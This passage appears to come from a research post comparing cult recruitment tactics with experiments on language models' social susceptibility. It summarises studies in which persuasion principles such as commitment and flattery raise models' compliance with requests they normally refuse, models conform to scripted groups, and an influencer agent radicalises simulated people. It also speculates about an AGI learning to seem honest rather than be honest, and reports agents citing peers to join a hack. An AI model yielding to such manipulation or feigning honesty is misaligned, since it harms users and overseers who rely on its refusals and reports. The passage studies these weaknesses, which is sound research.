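*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two routes by which a trait enters the self-image, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends or favourite celebrities admire wine expertise. He starts to learn about wine because their approval is rewarding, and later he feels proud even when he only imagines that approval. On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves drinking wine, so when he meets someone who talks about it with enthusiasm, he comes to admire them. He then becomes proud of being a connoisseur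 because someone he admires would approve of it. Byrnes says he is still hazy about some details of this second route.

Love-bombing gives newcomers people to admire before they have any view of the doctrine, which prepares them to accept it through those people. A group can also recruit through something the newcomer already loves. For example, a keen meditator who meets a sect's best meditators may admire their skill and then adopt their other beliefs and values.

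Since both routes end in Approval Reward, an AGI without it would take neither. If programmers did include it, Byrnes would prefer them to rely on the desire-first route, because he expects an AGI on the person-first route to learn to seem honest rather than to be honest. He would instead give the AGI an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, and hope that these grow into pride in being honest and clear with others.

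This might protect an AGI from flattery, but Hogg's theory suggests that it might still be vulnerable to a doctrine that explains everything, because such a doctrine also relieves confusion. Much would depend on whether the reward function responded to real understanding, which leads to successful predictions, or only to the feeling that a question was settled. In the second case, the AGI could come to admire whoever offered the most complete explanation, and then to take pride in believing it.

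### Costly demands as a filter

Many cults ask for sacrifices that seem to benefit nobody, such as wearing strange clothes or giving up ordinary pleasures. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, the economist Iannaccone (1992) offered an explanation that works even if every member is perfectly rational, so it doesn't depend on the demands breaking down the member's personality.

Laurence Iannaccone treats a religion as a club whose value to each member depends on how much the others put in. A congregation that sings loudly and looks after its sick is worth joining, but it also attracts people who enjoy the singing and never visit the sick. Leaders can't easily check how much effort each person makes. Demanding sacrifices that restrict members' outside activities helps in two ways. It discourages half-hearted people from joining, because they get much of their pleasure from those activities. It also makes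 the activities less rewarding for people who do join, so they put more into the group.

Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013) tested the model on 120 students in *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, using a laboratory game with no doctrine or group identity. Each player in a group of four had ten tokens. In the ordinary version, a player earned 1 experimental dollar for each token they kept, while each token given to the group earned every member 0.40, or 1.60 in total. The group earns the most if all four give everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own tokens.

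In the sacrifice version, players first chose how much value their kept tokens should lose. The lost value simply disappeared. The experimenters put players with similar choices together and applied the average choice to the whole group, so that a kept token could be worth as little as 0.55. A player's earnings were

earnings = (10 − *g*) × (value of a kept token) + 0.40 × (all tokens given)

where *g* is the number of tokens the player gave. If the other three players give everything, the earnings are as follows.

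| What the fourth player does | Kept token worth 1.00 | Kept token worth 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives all ten tokens | 16 | 16 |
| Keeps all ten tokens | 22 | 17.5 |

The sacrifice costs a full contributor nothing and a free rider 4.5 dollars. Free riding still pays slightly better, so the model predicts that a few free riders will get in.

The players behaved much as the model predicts. Among those who had already played the ordinary game, members of sacrifice groups gave an average of 3.75 tokens, compared with 1.34 in the other groups. Among those who had not, the averages were 4.89 and 2.50. Aimone and colleagues also classified players by how they responded to other people's contributions. Consistent free riders ended up in sacrifice groups only about 16 per cent of the time, compared with 42 to 59 per cent for the other types. Average earnings were slightly higher in the sacrifice groups,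 even though these groups destroyed some of their members' wealth.

Evidence from real communities is mixed. Earlier researchers found that religious communes outlasted secular ones, which fits the model if religious communes demand more. But in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) analysed 454 modern American communes and found no significant direct effect of religion on survival once they allowed for other factors. The number of residents, ownership of the land and the commune's age mattered instead. Religion is only a rough stand-in for costly demands, so this finding weakens one line of support for the model but doesn't refute it.

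Screening does not require members to have any distinctively human trait. It would work on AI agents that could choose which group to join, if they differed in how much they stood to gain from contributing. It would have no effect on identical copies of one agent in the same situation, because none would be less committed than the rest. Making outside activities less valuable would still affect the copies, as it would any agent that compares its options.

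Screening determines who is in a group without changing anyone's mind, so an observer who sees only the devoted members who remain will overestimate how much the group changed them. Similarly, if a developer tested a thousand variants of an AI system and kept the one that most readily gave up its other tasks for a cause, that variant would look like a convert even though no one had persuaded it.

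### What sacrifice does inside one mind

Other explanations concern what happens after a person has sacrificed something for the group. If they treat sunk costs as a reason to continue, they stay because they have already given up ten years, even if the eleventh will be no better. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts, such as "I am sensible" and "I gave my house to these people". Leaving would not bring back the years or the house, so the easiest way to relieve the discomfort is to think better of the group.

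Screening affects who joins without changing their opinions, whereas sunk costs and dissonance would increase commitment afterwards, even in someone who had joined by accident. One way to separate these effects would be to impose the same sacrifice on randomly chosen members. Screening could not explain any extra devotion among them, since they had not chosen the sacrifice.

*The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* reports that going through painful experiences together produces identity fusion, based on samples that include military veterans, fraternity and sorority members, football fans and martial arts practitioners. A harsh initiation could therefore bind those who get through it as well as filter recruits. How long the bond lasts is less clear, and the title of more recent work on shared bad experiences includes the words "but not forever".

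A planner that scores its options only by their future outcomes has no built-in tendency to honour sunk costs, but it could easily seem to have one. A cult member who has sold their house has nowhere to return to, and an agent that has deleted its other tools will find it harder to work elsewhere. A perfectly rational agent would count these as present disadvantages of leaving. An agent that remembers giving up a great deal for a project, but has lost its notes on why, may also reasonably treat the sacrifice as evidence that it had good reasons.

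Dissonance depends more on the AGI's design. A brain-like AGI with a high opinion of its own judgement would notice that a bad decision contradicted that opinion, and would ordinarily lower it. It would have a motive to excuse the decision only if admitting a mistake were painful in itself. Pride could make it painful, so an engineer who copies human pride to make an AGI honest may also copy some of the reluctance to admit having been fooled. Language models raise a separate question because they learned from people who rationalise.

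### Sleep loss and false confession

Exhaustion acts on the body. *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on sleep loss and giving in to pressure. The researchers recruited 88 undergraduates at Michigan State University for what seemed to be a series of computer tasks, and repeatedly warned them that pressing Escape would destroy valuable data. About a week after the first session, 44 students slept for eight hours in laboratory bedrooms and 44 stayed up all night under supervision. In the morning, the researchers asked everyone to sign a written account of their time in the study, which falsely stated that they had pressed the key.

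At the first request, 8 of the 44 rested students (18 per cent) and 22 of the 44 sleep-deprived students (50 per cent) signed. The odds of signing were 4.5 times as high in the sleep-deprived group, though with samples this small the true ratio could plausibly lie between 1.7 and 11.8. Students who refused saw the statement again, and after this second request the totals were 39 per cent of the rested group and 68 per cent of the sleep-deprived group.

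Sleep loss had the greatest effect on students who tended to give the first answer that came to mind. The researchers had measured this tendency a week earlier with trick questions, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Mood did not explain the signatures, and nearly everyone passed a check that they were reading and understanding the materials.

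Signing a confession doesn't show that the signer believes it, though. None of the students gave a detailed account of how they had pressed the key, and they did not know what signing would lead to. In *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, Krizan and Curran (2024) call the experimental evidence preliminary and describe two ways sleep loss might produce a false confession. A tired suspect may agree to anything to get some rest, while knowing it is untrue, or their memory and attention may be so impaired that they come to believe they are guilty.

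Some evidence suggests that losing sleep changes what people remember. In *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016) kept young adults awake for a night, then gave them misleading information about events. They were more likely than rested people to include the misinformation when they later recalled those events. The same happened after a week with only five hours in bed each night, which is closer to life in a busy commune than a single night awake.

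Evidence that cults rely on any of this is much weaker. It comes largely from former members' accounts of early prayers, late meetings and poor food, which rarely compare members with similar people outside. A group may also keep its members short of sleep simply because it has a lot of work to do. None of these experiments studied cult members or tested hunger. A tired recruit is probably easier to push into agreement, but there is little evidence of how much any cult's hold on its members depends on tiredness.

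### Can an AI system be exhausted?

As people tire, they think less well and need rest more. Krizan and Curran compare the need for sleep with hunger and note that tired people are poor judges of how impaired they are. An artificial system could have one of these features without the others.

Too little computing time is the closest equivalent to the loss of careful thought caused by sleep deprivation. If a brain-like AGI has to answer before it has considered many thoughts, it is more likely to accept the first appealing one, as the impulsive students in the confession study were. A group that controlled the system's schedule could exploit this by demanding immediate answers. But the system would not long for the questions to stop, and it would recover as soon as it got more time. Users can already set how long many language models reason, so researchers could fairly easily repeat the false-confession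 experiment on them, with a short time limit instead of a sleepless night.

**Very long working contexts** are less like fatigue. A language model's context is the text it has to work with, including its instructions and the record of the task so far. As this text grows, models can overlook or misuse details that they would handle well in a short document. A tired clerk may make the same mistakes, but the model makes them because of the amount of competing material, and starting again with a short context removes that cause. A brain-like AGI would store what it learned in a lasting world model, so it might not have this weakness, but clearing its workspace would also do less to undo what a long exposure had taught it.

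*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (2026) reports a direct experiment on relentless work, with 3,680 sessions across three language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The experimenters told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document according to strict rules. In half the sessions, the manager quickly accepted the summary and gave clear feedback. In the rest, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times, saying only that it still did not fully meet the rules. The experimenters also varied the pay, how polite the manager was and whether poor workers might be "shut down and replaced". Afterwards, the agents rated political statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

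Agents that had done the grinding work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system. The shift was only about 2 to 5 per cent of the scale, or very roughly a quarter of a point at most. Sonnet's shift was still 0.6 standard deviations, because its answers varied little between sessions. Sonnet also became more favourable to redistribution and trade unions, while the other two models did not. Responses changed most on the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Rude managers and unfair pay made no big difference.

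This was probably not exhaustion. The grinding condition combined extra work with unexplained rejection, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A fresh agent that only read a record of the same treatment might reach the same view of the manager. Testing for something like fatigue would require comparing six rounds of revision with useful explanations to six without any. The change was also in the wrong direction for the cult analogy. Sleep-deprived students went along with the authority in front of them, while the overworked agents became more critical of theirs.

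*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* leans towards a persona-based explanation. Language models have learned from a great deal of writing by people with tedious jobs and unreasonable bosses, and a model in that situation may take on the character of such a person. Some of the agents' writing also showed that they knew they were in a study. The survey measured what the agents said, and the researchers left for later the question of whether they would work less carefully or sabotage a task.

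A smaller follow-up is more relevant to lock-in. The researchers asked agents to write a short note for a future instance of themselves, then gave these notes to new agents doing the easy version of the job. The notes rarely mentioned politics, but they almost always described the working conditions. Agents that inherited notes from grinding sessions expressed more radical attitudes on average, even though their own work was pleasant. A person can recover from a bad week with rest, but a note has the same effect on every agent that reads it until someone edits or deletes it.

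A brain-like AGI would not need notes, because its critic would learn from the work directly. If its reward function punished rejected work, thoughts of the manager who rejected it would become unpleasant and might stay that way for some time under a better manager. The system could have this learned aversion without any loss of ability. The need for rest would also have to come from the reward function. Computing power is expensive, so programmers might include something like it by giving the system a small penalty for every second it spends on a question. An interrogator who would accept only one answer could then make the penalty grow until the system preferred to sign a statement it knew was false, even though it was thinking clearly.

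## Why language models can behave as if they had social needs

The overworked agents had no bodies that could tire, but their answers shifted slightly towards those one might expect from people in bad jobs. Language models show many similar effects. For example, they often give way to majorities, and they comply more readily with someone who flatters them or claims to be family. In people, such behaviour comes at least partly from social drives. If the same were true of language models, that would suggest that capable minds can acquire social needs that nobody built in, and a brain-like AGI might do so too. But if the models are only reproducing what people do, their behaviour is poor evidence about machines that learn differently.

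### How text can stand in for a need

If nineteen people in a meeting transcript have said they prefer the red logo, a model that has learned to predict human text will predict that the twentieth will agree. Some people in such transcripts agreed because they were afraid of looking difficult, some because they assumed that so many colleagues were probably right, and some because they wanted the meeting to end. The model can learn the pattern these motives left in the text without having any of them. If a developer then has the model speak as the twentieth participant, it will tend to agree too.

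Further training can strengthen the habit. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, point out that human text is full of people deferring to experts, returning favours and keeping commitments. Developers then train the models on feedback from human raters, who prefer polite, cooperative replies. Meincke and colleagues think this also teaches models to yield to social pressure as people do, though they say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models.

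In this later training, human approval does determine the reward. The training could leave a model with only a habit of giving agreeable answers, or it could give the model the aim of being approved of, which would lead it to look for new ways to win approval. Both would produce much the same replies in familiar situations, so they are hard to tell apart in ordinary conversation.

A brain-like AGI that read a transcript of nineteen people agreeing would learn only that the twentieth speaker will probably agree too. If it were the twentieth speaker, it would need its own reason to agree. It might agree because the other nineteen could know something it doesn't, which doesn't require any interest in their company. A hybrid that began as a language model could also inherit that model's habits.

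### Normative and informational influence

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished between normative influence, which is agreeing with a group to be accepted, and informational influence, which is agreeing because the group may be right. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, explain that normative influence can also come from fear of rejection and tends to appear when others are watching, while informational influence can change what a person believes in private.

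Informational influence can be strong in a perfectly rational learner. Suppose a learner is 90 per cent sure that the answer to a question is A rather than B. Three others, who judge independently and are each right 70 per cent of the time, all say B. The learner's odds on A were 9 to 1, and each of the three answers multiplies them by 3/7:

9 × (3/7)³ ≈ 0.71

That leaves about a 41 per cent chance that A is right, so the learner should switch. If the learner had started out 99.9 per cent sure of A, the same three answers would only have lowered its confidence to 98.7 per cent. A rational learner should therefore yield more easily on hard questions than on obvious ones. It should also check whether the others judged independently, since three copies of one language model that share a mistake provide little more evidence than one.

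Normative influence should instead depend on who will see the answer. It can also work when the correct answer is obvious or when there is no correct answer.

### Asch's experiment with language models

In Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiment from the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched a standard line after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. They followed the actors on roughly 37 per cent of these trials, though the right answer was easy to see.

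Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, adapted this test for 12 open models that can read images, and added similar tasks with colours and dots. They tested each model only on images for which it always answered correctly on its own. When the prompt reported that other participants had chosen the wrong answer, all the models made more mistakes, and some gave the group's answer almost every time.

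Part of this conformity looks like weighing evidence. In one model, it rose almost perfectly in step with the difficulty of the colour comparison (a rank correlation of 0.97) and fell markedly when even a fifth of the other participants gave the right answer. But across the models, confidence in the correct answer didn't consistently protect against conformity, whereas in a rational learner it would. The models also conformed more to participants who shared their assigned nationality, ethnicity or group, even when the group was only an arbitrary letter, such as "Group X". Informational influence can't explain this, because a shared letter is no evidence of how well someone judges colours. It can be explained by people's habit of siding with their own group, which appears throughout the training text.

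Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, got almost the opposite result with three other open models. Five scripted participants gave a wrong answer, and the models ignored them in nearly every trial. The models worked with text, and one reply mentions a line of "15 units", so they may have read off the correct length, which would be far easier than comparing two similar colours in an image.

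Bose then told the models that they were taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. Meta's two Llama models still hardly ever conformed. The conformity rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B rose from 0 to 83.3 per cent, more than twice the human rate. On an equivalent task with invented strings of symbols, which the model is unlikely to have met in training, its rate was 39.2 per cent. In some replies, it gave the correct answer and then explained that it was following the group.

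A need for acceptance should not depend on whether the prompt names a famous experiment. The model may have recognised the experiment and responded as expected, or it may have treated the word "conformity" as an instruction. Bose's data can't distinguish between these explanations, but neither involves normative or informational influence. The larger Llama model showed a stronger sign of recall when the prompt also described it as warm and cooperative, conforming on 46.2 per cent of trials in the textbook version and 3.8 per cent in the invented one.

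Newer models conform too, at least when the question is open. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on ten sentences with a missing word. One sentence described a plain-looking soup as surprisingly ___. The researchers had each model fill in each blank a hundred times to see which words it favoured. They then offered each model a choice of words, first alone and then after up to ten invented participants had all picked the one it chose less often.

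| The group's word | Average shift towards it with ten participants |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often wrote itself | 49 points |
| A word it never wrote, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| A word it never wrote, with some shared meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never wrote, far from its favourite in meaning | 0 points |

Increasing the number of participants from five to ten made almost no difference. For words the models already used, the shift ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

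Rajasekaran and Vasileiou compare the first row to informational influence and the others to something closer to normative influence, but they don't claim that the models feel social pressure. The normative label is still hard to defend. A word that a model writes one time in a hundred has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in a hundred trials, so some of the "never written" words may still have been plausible answers for the model. Asch's participants gave answers they could see were wrong, whereas these models moved only towards words that could reasonably fit. The whole table looks more like informational influence, which weakens as the group's answer becomes less believable.

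The researchers also suggest that someone could lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps. Many cults introduce their doctrine in a similarly gradual way. But the experiment tested each step separately, and this approach works only if a model treats each word it has accepted as the starting point for the next.

### When others can see the answer

A more direct test of normative influence changes only who will see the answer. Bellina and colleagues did this with a hundred pairs of statements, telling each model either that the other participants would see its answer or that they would not. Most of the 12 models conformed more when the answer was public.

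Bito and colleagues used a question with no right answer. They asked six models to vote on whether a group of twenty should display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference and reported that a few colleagues favoured the other fruit. In one version the ballot was secret, and in the other everyone would see each member's vote. Four of the six models followed their colleagues more often in the open ballot. GPT-5.1 did not, but it conformed much more once the prompt also said that the vote would count in its performance review. Saying that the team would go on working together had a similar effect.

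Bito and colleagues also tested informational influence by telling the models that the colleagues in the scenario had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. Five of the six models, including GPT-5.1, then conformed more. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, did not respond to the social conditions either.

The models in these experiments showed the outward pattern of normative influence. But the fruit vote is weak evidence for general claims because it used a single question. Five of the models also ran with little or no randomness, so 120 repetitions of the same prompt provide much less information than 120 different questions would. The performance review prompt described an employee with a job to lose and colleagues to meet the next day. The model had neither, but it voted as such an employee might.

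### Agreement on meaningless choices

In August 2026, news reports described groups of up to 1,000 AI agents that came to agree without being asked to (e.g. Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). The research first appeared in a 2024 preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, and used models from around that year.

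Each agent started with one of two arbitrary opinions, assigned at random. The researchers repeatedly picked one agent, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and got no reward for agreeing. In groups of fifty, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all twenty simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

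Almost all the models followed the same equation. If *m* is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the chance that an agent picks the first is

P(*m*) = ½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1]

where tanh is a function that rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of the group hold the first opinion, so that *m* = 0.2. With β = 1, an agent picks that opinion about 60 per cent of the time, which leaves the balance roughly as it was. With β = 2, it does so 69 per cent of the time, so the majority tends to grow, and the larger majority then has a stronger pull on the next agent.

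For most models, β fell as groups got larger. The researchers estimated that agreement becomes very unlikely above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold with 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

Informational influence does not apply here, because neither option is better. Nothing in the set-up suggests normative influence either, since no one gains or loses standing by choosing. Only the other agents' choices distinguish the options in the prompt, so a model that simply continues the most common item in a list would behave the same way. As De Marzo told Öz, the results show only that "a basic ingredient" of cooperation is in place.

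De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the procedure with nine models and a hundred pairs of real opinions. The models now had preferences of their own, so the equation needed another term:

P(*m*) = ½ {tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

Here *h* is the model's bias towards the first opinion. An agent is equally likely to choose either opinion when *m* = −*h*. If *h* is 0.6, for example, cancelling the bias takes an opposing majority of 80 per cent.

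When fifty agents running Gemma 3 27B started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they settled on gender self-identification. When 90 per cent started with biological sex classification, virtually every run ended with that view, and such a majority could outlast the agents that had created it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, agents running the same model always returned to renewable energy, however the group began. A strong enough bias can therefore overcome the pull of the majority. The prompt again contained no reason to agree, only a request for the opinion each agent wanted to support.

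### Flattery, family and small first steps

Love-bombing relies on liking and a sense of shared identity, two of the seven principles of persuasion that the psychologist Robert Cialdini made famous. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, tested these principles on GPT-4o mini in *Call Me A Jerk* (2025). In 28,000 conversations, they asked the model for things it normally refuses. Adding a principle of persuasion raised its compliance from 33.3 to 72.0 per cent.

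The 2026 study by Meincke and colleagues used a more serious request and three newer models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent. The table shows the compliance rate without and with each principle. The 2025 figures are for a mild request, to insult the user.

| Principle | GPT-4o mini (2025) | Three reasoning models (2026) |
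|---|---|---|
| Commitment: agreeing to something smaller first | 19 → 100 | 47 → 83 |
| Unity: a shared identity, such as family | 2 → 47 | 23 → 45 |
| Social proof: others do it too | 90 → 96 | 57 → 76 |
| Authority: an expert is involved | 32 → 72 | 25 → 35 |
| Scarcity: time is short | 13 → 85 | 54 → 63 |
| Liking: praise for the model | 28 → 50 | 19 → 26 |
| Reciprocity: a favour to return | 12 → 23 | 24 → 31 |

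Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles in the table, because much depends on the exact wording. Scarcity, for example, raised compliance by 72 points in 2025 but only 9 in 2026, when the request, the models and the way of suggesting that time was short were all different. The evidence for a general effect is stronger. In 2026, compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

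Authority and social proof can work as information, because a request from an expert or from many people may be more legitimate than it looks. Liking and unity are closer to normative influence, but they don't have to involve a wish for affection. In human writing, people tend to help those who praise them and to make exceptions for relatives, and a model may continue the pattern. The reasoning models sometimes identified the attempt at persuasion, and one wrote that the user was trying to "butter me up". They were more resistant than GPT-4o mini, but still quite susceptible.

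Commitment affects language models in a way that resembles the cult tactic of asking for a little before asking for a lot. A person who has taken the small step may take the larger one partly to avoid cognitive dissonance. A model complies for the simpler reason that the conversation already shows the assistant answering a similar request, which makes another answer the most likely continuation.

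Bose's results are also weak evidence against language models having a general discomfort with inconsistency. In Bose's test of sunk costs, gpt-oss-120B was no more willing to continue a project when someone had already invested in it. But this result comes from only one model, which Meincke and colleagues did not test.

A sharper test of dissonance would ask a model for its opinion, have it write an essay against that opinion, and then ask for its opinion again. Another copy of the model would read the same essay, attributed to someone else. If both copies changed their answers equally, the essay's arguments would be enough to explain the change. If only the copy that wrote the essay changed its answer, and mainly when the prompt had let it choose whether to write, the result would look much more like human dissonance.

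### Making a belief more extreme

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to play 3,309 people, with backgrounds taken from an American social survey. Another copy of the model acted as an influencer, trying to make each simulated person's beliefs more extreme in a thirty-turn conversation. Every five turns, the researchers asked the simulated person how important the belief was, how warmly they felt towards its supporters and opponents, and how much money and time they would give. They also asked whether the person would join a protest that might turn violent, or go to war for the belief.

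In the "resonance" condition, the influencer reinforced a belief the target already held. In the "persuasion" condition, it promoted one the target considered unimportant. Both had a control in which the influencer discussed the belief neutrally. The researchers compared them with

Δ = (resonance − its control) − (persuasion − its control)

so a positive Δ means that reinforcement had the larger effect. Both approaches made the targets more extreme on all six measures, and Δ was positive on all six. Qwen3-8B, a different model, gave similar results.

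This seems to fit the person who joins a sect through something they already love, but the comparison wasn't fair. Targets chose their unimportant belief from a list of trivial ones, such as tea being more relaxing than coffee, while the beliefs they already held concerned things like family finances and satisfying work. It is harder to imagine someone fighting for a belief about tea, whether or not the belief is new. A fair test would promote a new belief as serious as the one they already held.

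Another problem is that some targets may simply have moved towards figures that came up in conversation. The influencer's instructions stated that it would spend 80 hours a week and $10,000 a month on the belief, whereas the neutral influencer would spend nothing. Bose found that gpt-oss-120B relied almost completely on a suggested number when estimating invented quantities, such as what a fictional person would spend on a belief. Seckin and colleagues partly answer this objection. Related beliefs also became more extreme, while an unimportant belief stayed comparatively stable, so the targets were not just giving higher numbers to every question.

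There is little sign that the targets had a special hunger for affection. Flattery and emotional support radicalised them, but so did unverified claims, which work through information, and no tactic was best on every measure. More importantly, the targets were playing humans, and a good performance of a person under pressure from an extremist might well include becoming more extreme. By the end of the conversation, the targets dropped the role in about 6 to 8 per cent of answers and explained that an AI has no money or feelings. Seckin and colleagues removed these answers and found the same overall pattern, but the remaining answers came from models that were still in character.

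### The lobster religion

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) describes Crustafarianism, a religion that an agent called RenBot announced there. The religion compares an agent's limited working memory to a shell and teaches that the agent, like a lobster, must shed what is stale and keep what is true. It has five tenets and 32 verses and, according to its website, 1,061 adherents.

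This is weak evidence that a machine invented a faith because it fears death, since nobody knows how much of it the agents produced by themselves. Hyde gives no figure for the share of posts that humans prompted, but reports that most critical commentary has been about this question. *MIT Technology Review* called the site "AI theatre", and *Forbes* said that humans were directing the agents.

Even posts written without direct human prompting would not show that the models had a social need. Models were trained on a lot of scripture and forum jokes, so a mock religion is an unsurprising thing for them to write on a site that looks like a forum. The number of adherents is also little evidence of a need, because agents could join without giving up anything they were otherwise working towards.

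In a more serious case in July 2026, agents joined a group action that some of them had called wrong and cited their peers to justify it, according to Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack*.

### What would show a drive

In nearly all these experiments, the model lost nothing by agreeing. A drive should compete with other goals, as approval did in the earlier example of a planner that weighs it against task value. Researchers could give an agent a scored task and let it give up points to be accepted by a group that has no effect on the task. If the agent will give up at most 4 points for 8 units of approval, it values approval at about half a point per unit. A stable rate across many tasks would be good evidence of a drive.

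A model might also act as if it had social needs because it is playing a lonely person, so the experiment would have to vary the character. A need that belongs to the model rather than the character should persist when the role changes. The effects look fragile so far, since Bose found that a one-sentence description of the model's personality could remove, weaken or reverse them, depending on the effect. These descriptions came close to instructions on how to answer, though, because the agreeable character valued "group harmony" and the disagreeable one was comfortable with dissent.

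On Byrnes's account, people's desire for approval works even when they are alone, so a model that conforms less in private may only be following a script about public behaviour. Conformity would be better evidence of something like a social need if it remained when nobody would see the answer and the others' choices carried no information. De Marzo's meaningless options come close to these conditions. To rule out simple copying, researchers could present the same list once as other agents' opinions and once as the colours of beads in a jar. If the model followed the beads just as strongly, the effect would not be social.

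Behaviour alone may never settle the matter, so researchers have begun to look inside the models. Bito et al. recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B with and without the open ballot, and with and without the colleagues' extra knowledge of the room. The two changes shifted activity in different directions in the model's earlier layers, which the researchers take as a sign that normative and informational conformity may work differently inside it. Their analysis was still in progress, and the difference could also arise because one added sentence was about ballots and the other about wall colours, which the model would represent differently in any case.

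Changing the internal state directly would give stronger evidence. If weakening it reduced conformity in many unrelated tasks, the state would be a cause of conformity and not just an effect of the prompt. It could still belong to the character the model is playing, because a model that writes a nervous person's lines probably has to represent nervousness somehow. A drive of the model's own should be active whatever character it plays, and should lead it to seek acceptance even when nothing in the prompt suggests doing so.

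A brain-like AGI would be easier to test, because its programmers could set the approval term in its reward function to zero, retrain it and see how much conformity was left. Any remaining conformity would have to come from practical advantage or from treating other people's views as evidence. The programmers could then tell these two causes apart by keeping its answers secret and varying how reliable and independent those people were.

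## Information control

Treating other people's views as evidence is sensible, but it gives power to whoever decides which views and facts a learner sees. Information control is the use of that power by hiding evidence, selecting it or flooding the learner with one kind. Lifton called the version found in cults milieu control. Information control works even on targets who feel neither lonely nor guilty, because every learner's conclusions depend on the data it gets and on its assumptions about how that data was selected.

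### A censored newsletter

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a belief. In its simplest form, it reads

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim and a ratio below 1 counts against it. In the earlier conformity example, each of the three judges who said B contributed a ratio of 3/7. With a lot of evidence, it's easier to add logarithms than to multiply ratios. On the natural log scale, 0 means even odds, and every 2.3 points up or down multiplies or divides the odds by ten.

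Suppose a sect teaches that its regime of prayer and fasting cures an illness. If the doctrine is true, a sick member who follows the regime has a 0.7 chance of recovering within a month. If it is false, the chance is 0.4, since many people get better anyway. Each recovery has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, which adds 0.56 to the log odds that the doctrine is true. Each failure has a ratio of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which subtracts 0.69.

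The doctrine is false, and of a hundred sick members, 40 recover and 60 do not. The sect's newsletter reports every recovery but hides 80 per cent of the failures, so its readers see 40 recoveries and 12 failures. Learners who start by giving the doctrine even odds of being true reach very different conclusions, depending on what they know about the newsletter.

| What the learner has | Log odds for the doctrine | Odds |
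|---|---|---|
| All 100 results | −19.2 | 220 million to 1 against |
| The 52 reports, taken at face value | +14.1 | 1.3 million to 1 in favour |
| The 52 reports, the editor's rule and the 48 gaps | −19.2 | 220 million to 1 against |
| The 52 reports and the editor's rule, but no sight of the gaps | −5.7 | 290 to 1 against |

The trusting reader in the second row becomes almost certain of a falsehood, although every report in the newsletter is true and the reader's arithmetic is correct. A reader who knows the editor's rule and has a list of everyone who began the regime can correct for the missing reports completely, because the editor omits only failures and so all 48 unreported patients must be failures.

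The last reader knows the rule but doesn't know how many patients there were. If the doctrine were true, a hundred patients would produce about 70 reported recoveries and 6 reported failures, so 92 per cent of reports would be good. If it were false, they would produce 40 and 12, or 77 per cent good, which is the mix in the newsletter. For this reader, the 40 recoveries add only 7.2 to the log odds that the doctrine is true, and the 12 failures subtract 12.9. The censor has destroyed a lot of evidence but hasn't misled this reader, as it could a reader who didn't account for the rule.

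Even a mild filter that hid 28 of the 60 failures would push the trusting reader's estimate of success just past even odds. Ordinary feedback would not expose the filter. A brain-like AGI corrects its world model when a prediction fails, but if it had learned to expect good news in 77 per cent of newsletter reports, its predictions would keep coming true. Its mistake would be to treat the reports as a fair sample of patients, and no later issue of the newsletter would contradict that assumption.

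Flooding exploits the further assumption that reports are independent. If the newsletter reports the same recovery ten times under different names, a reader who counts these as ten separate recoveries will multiply their odds by about 269 instead of 1.75.

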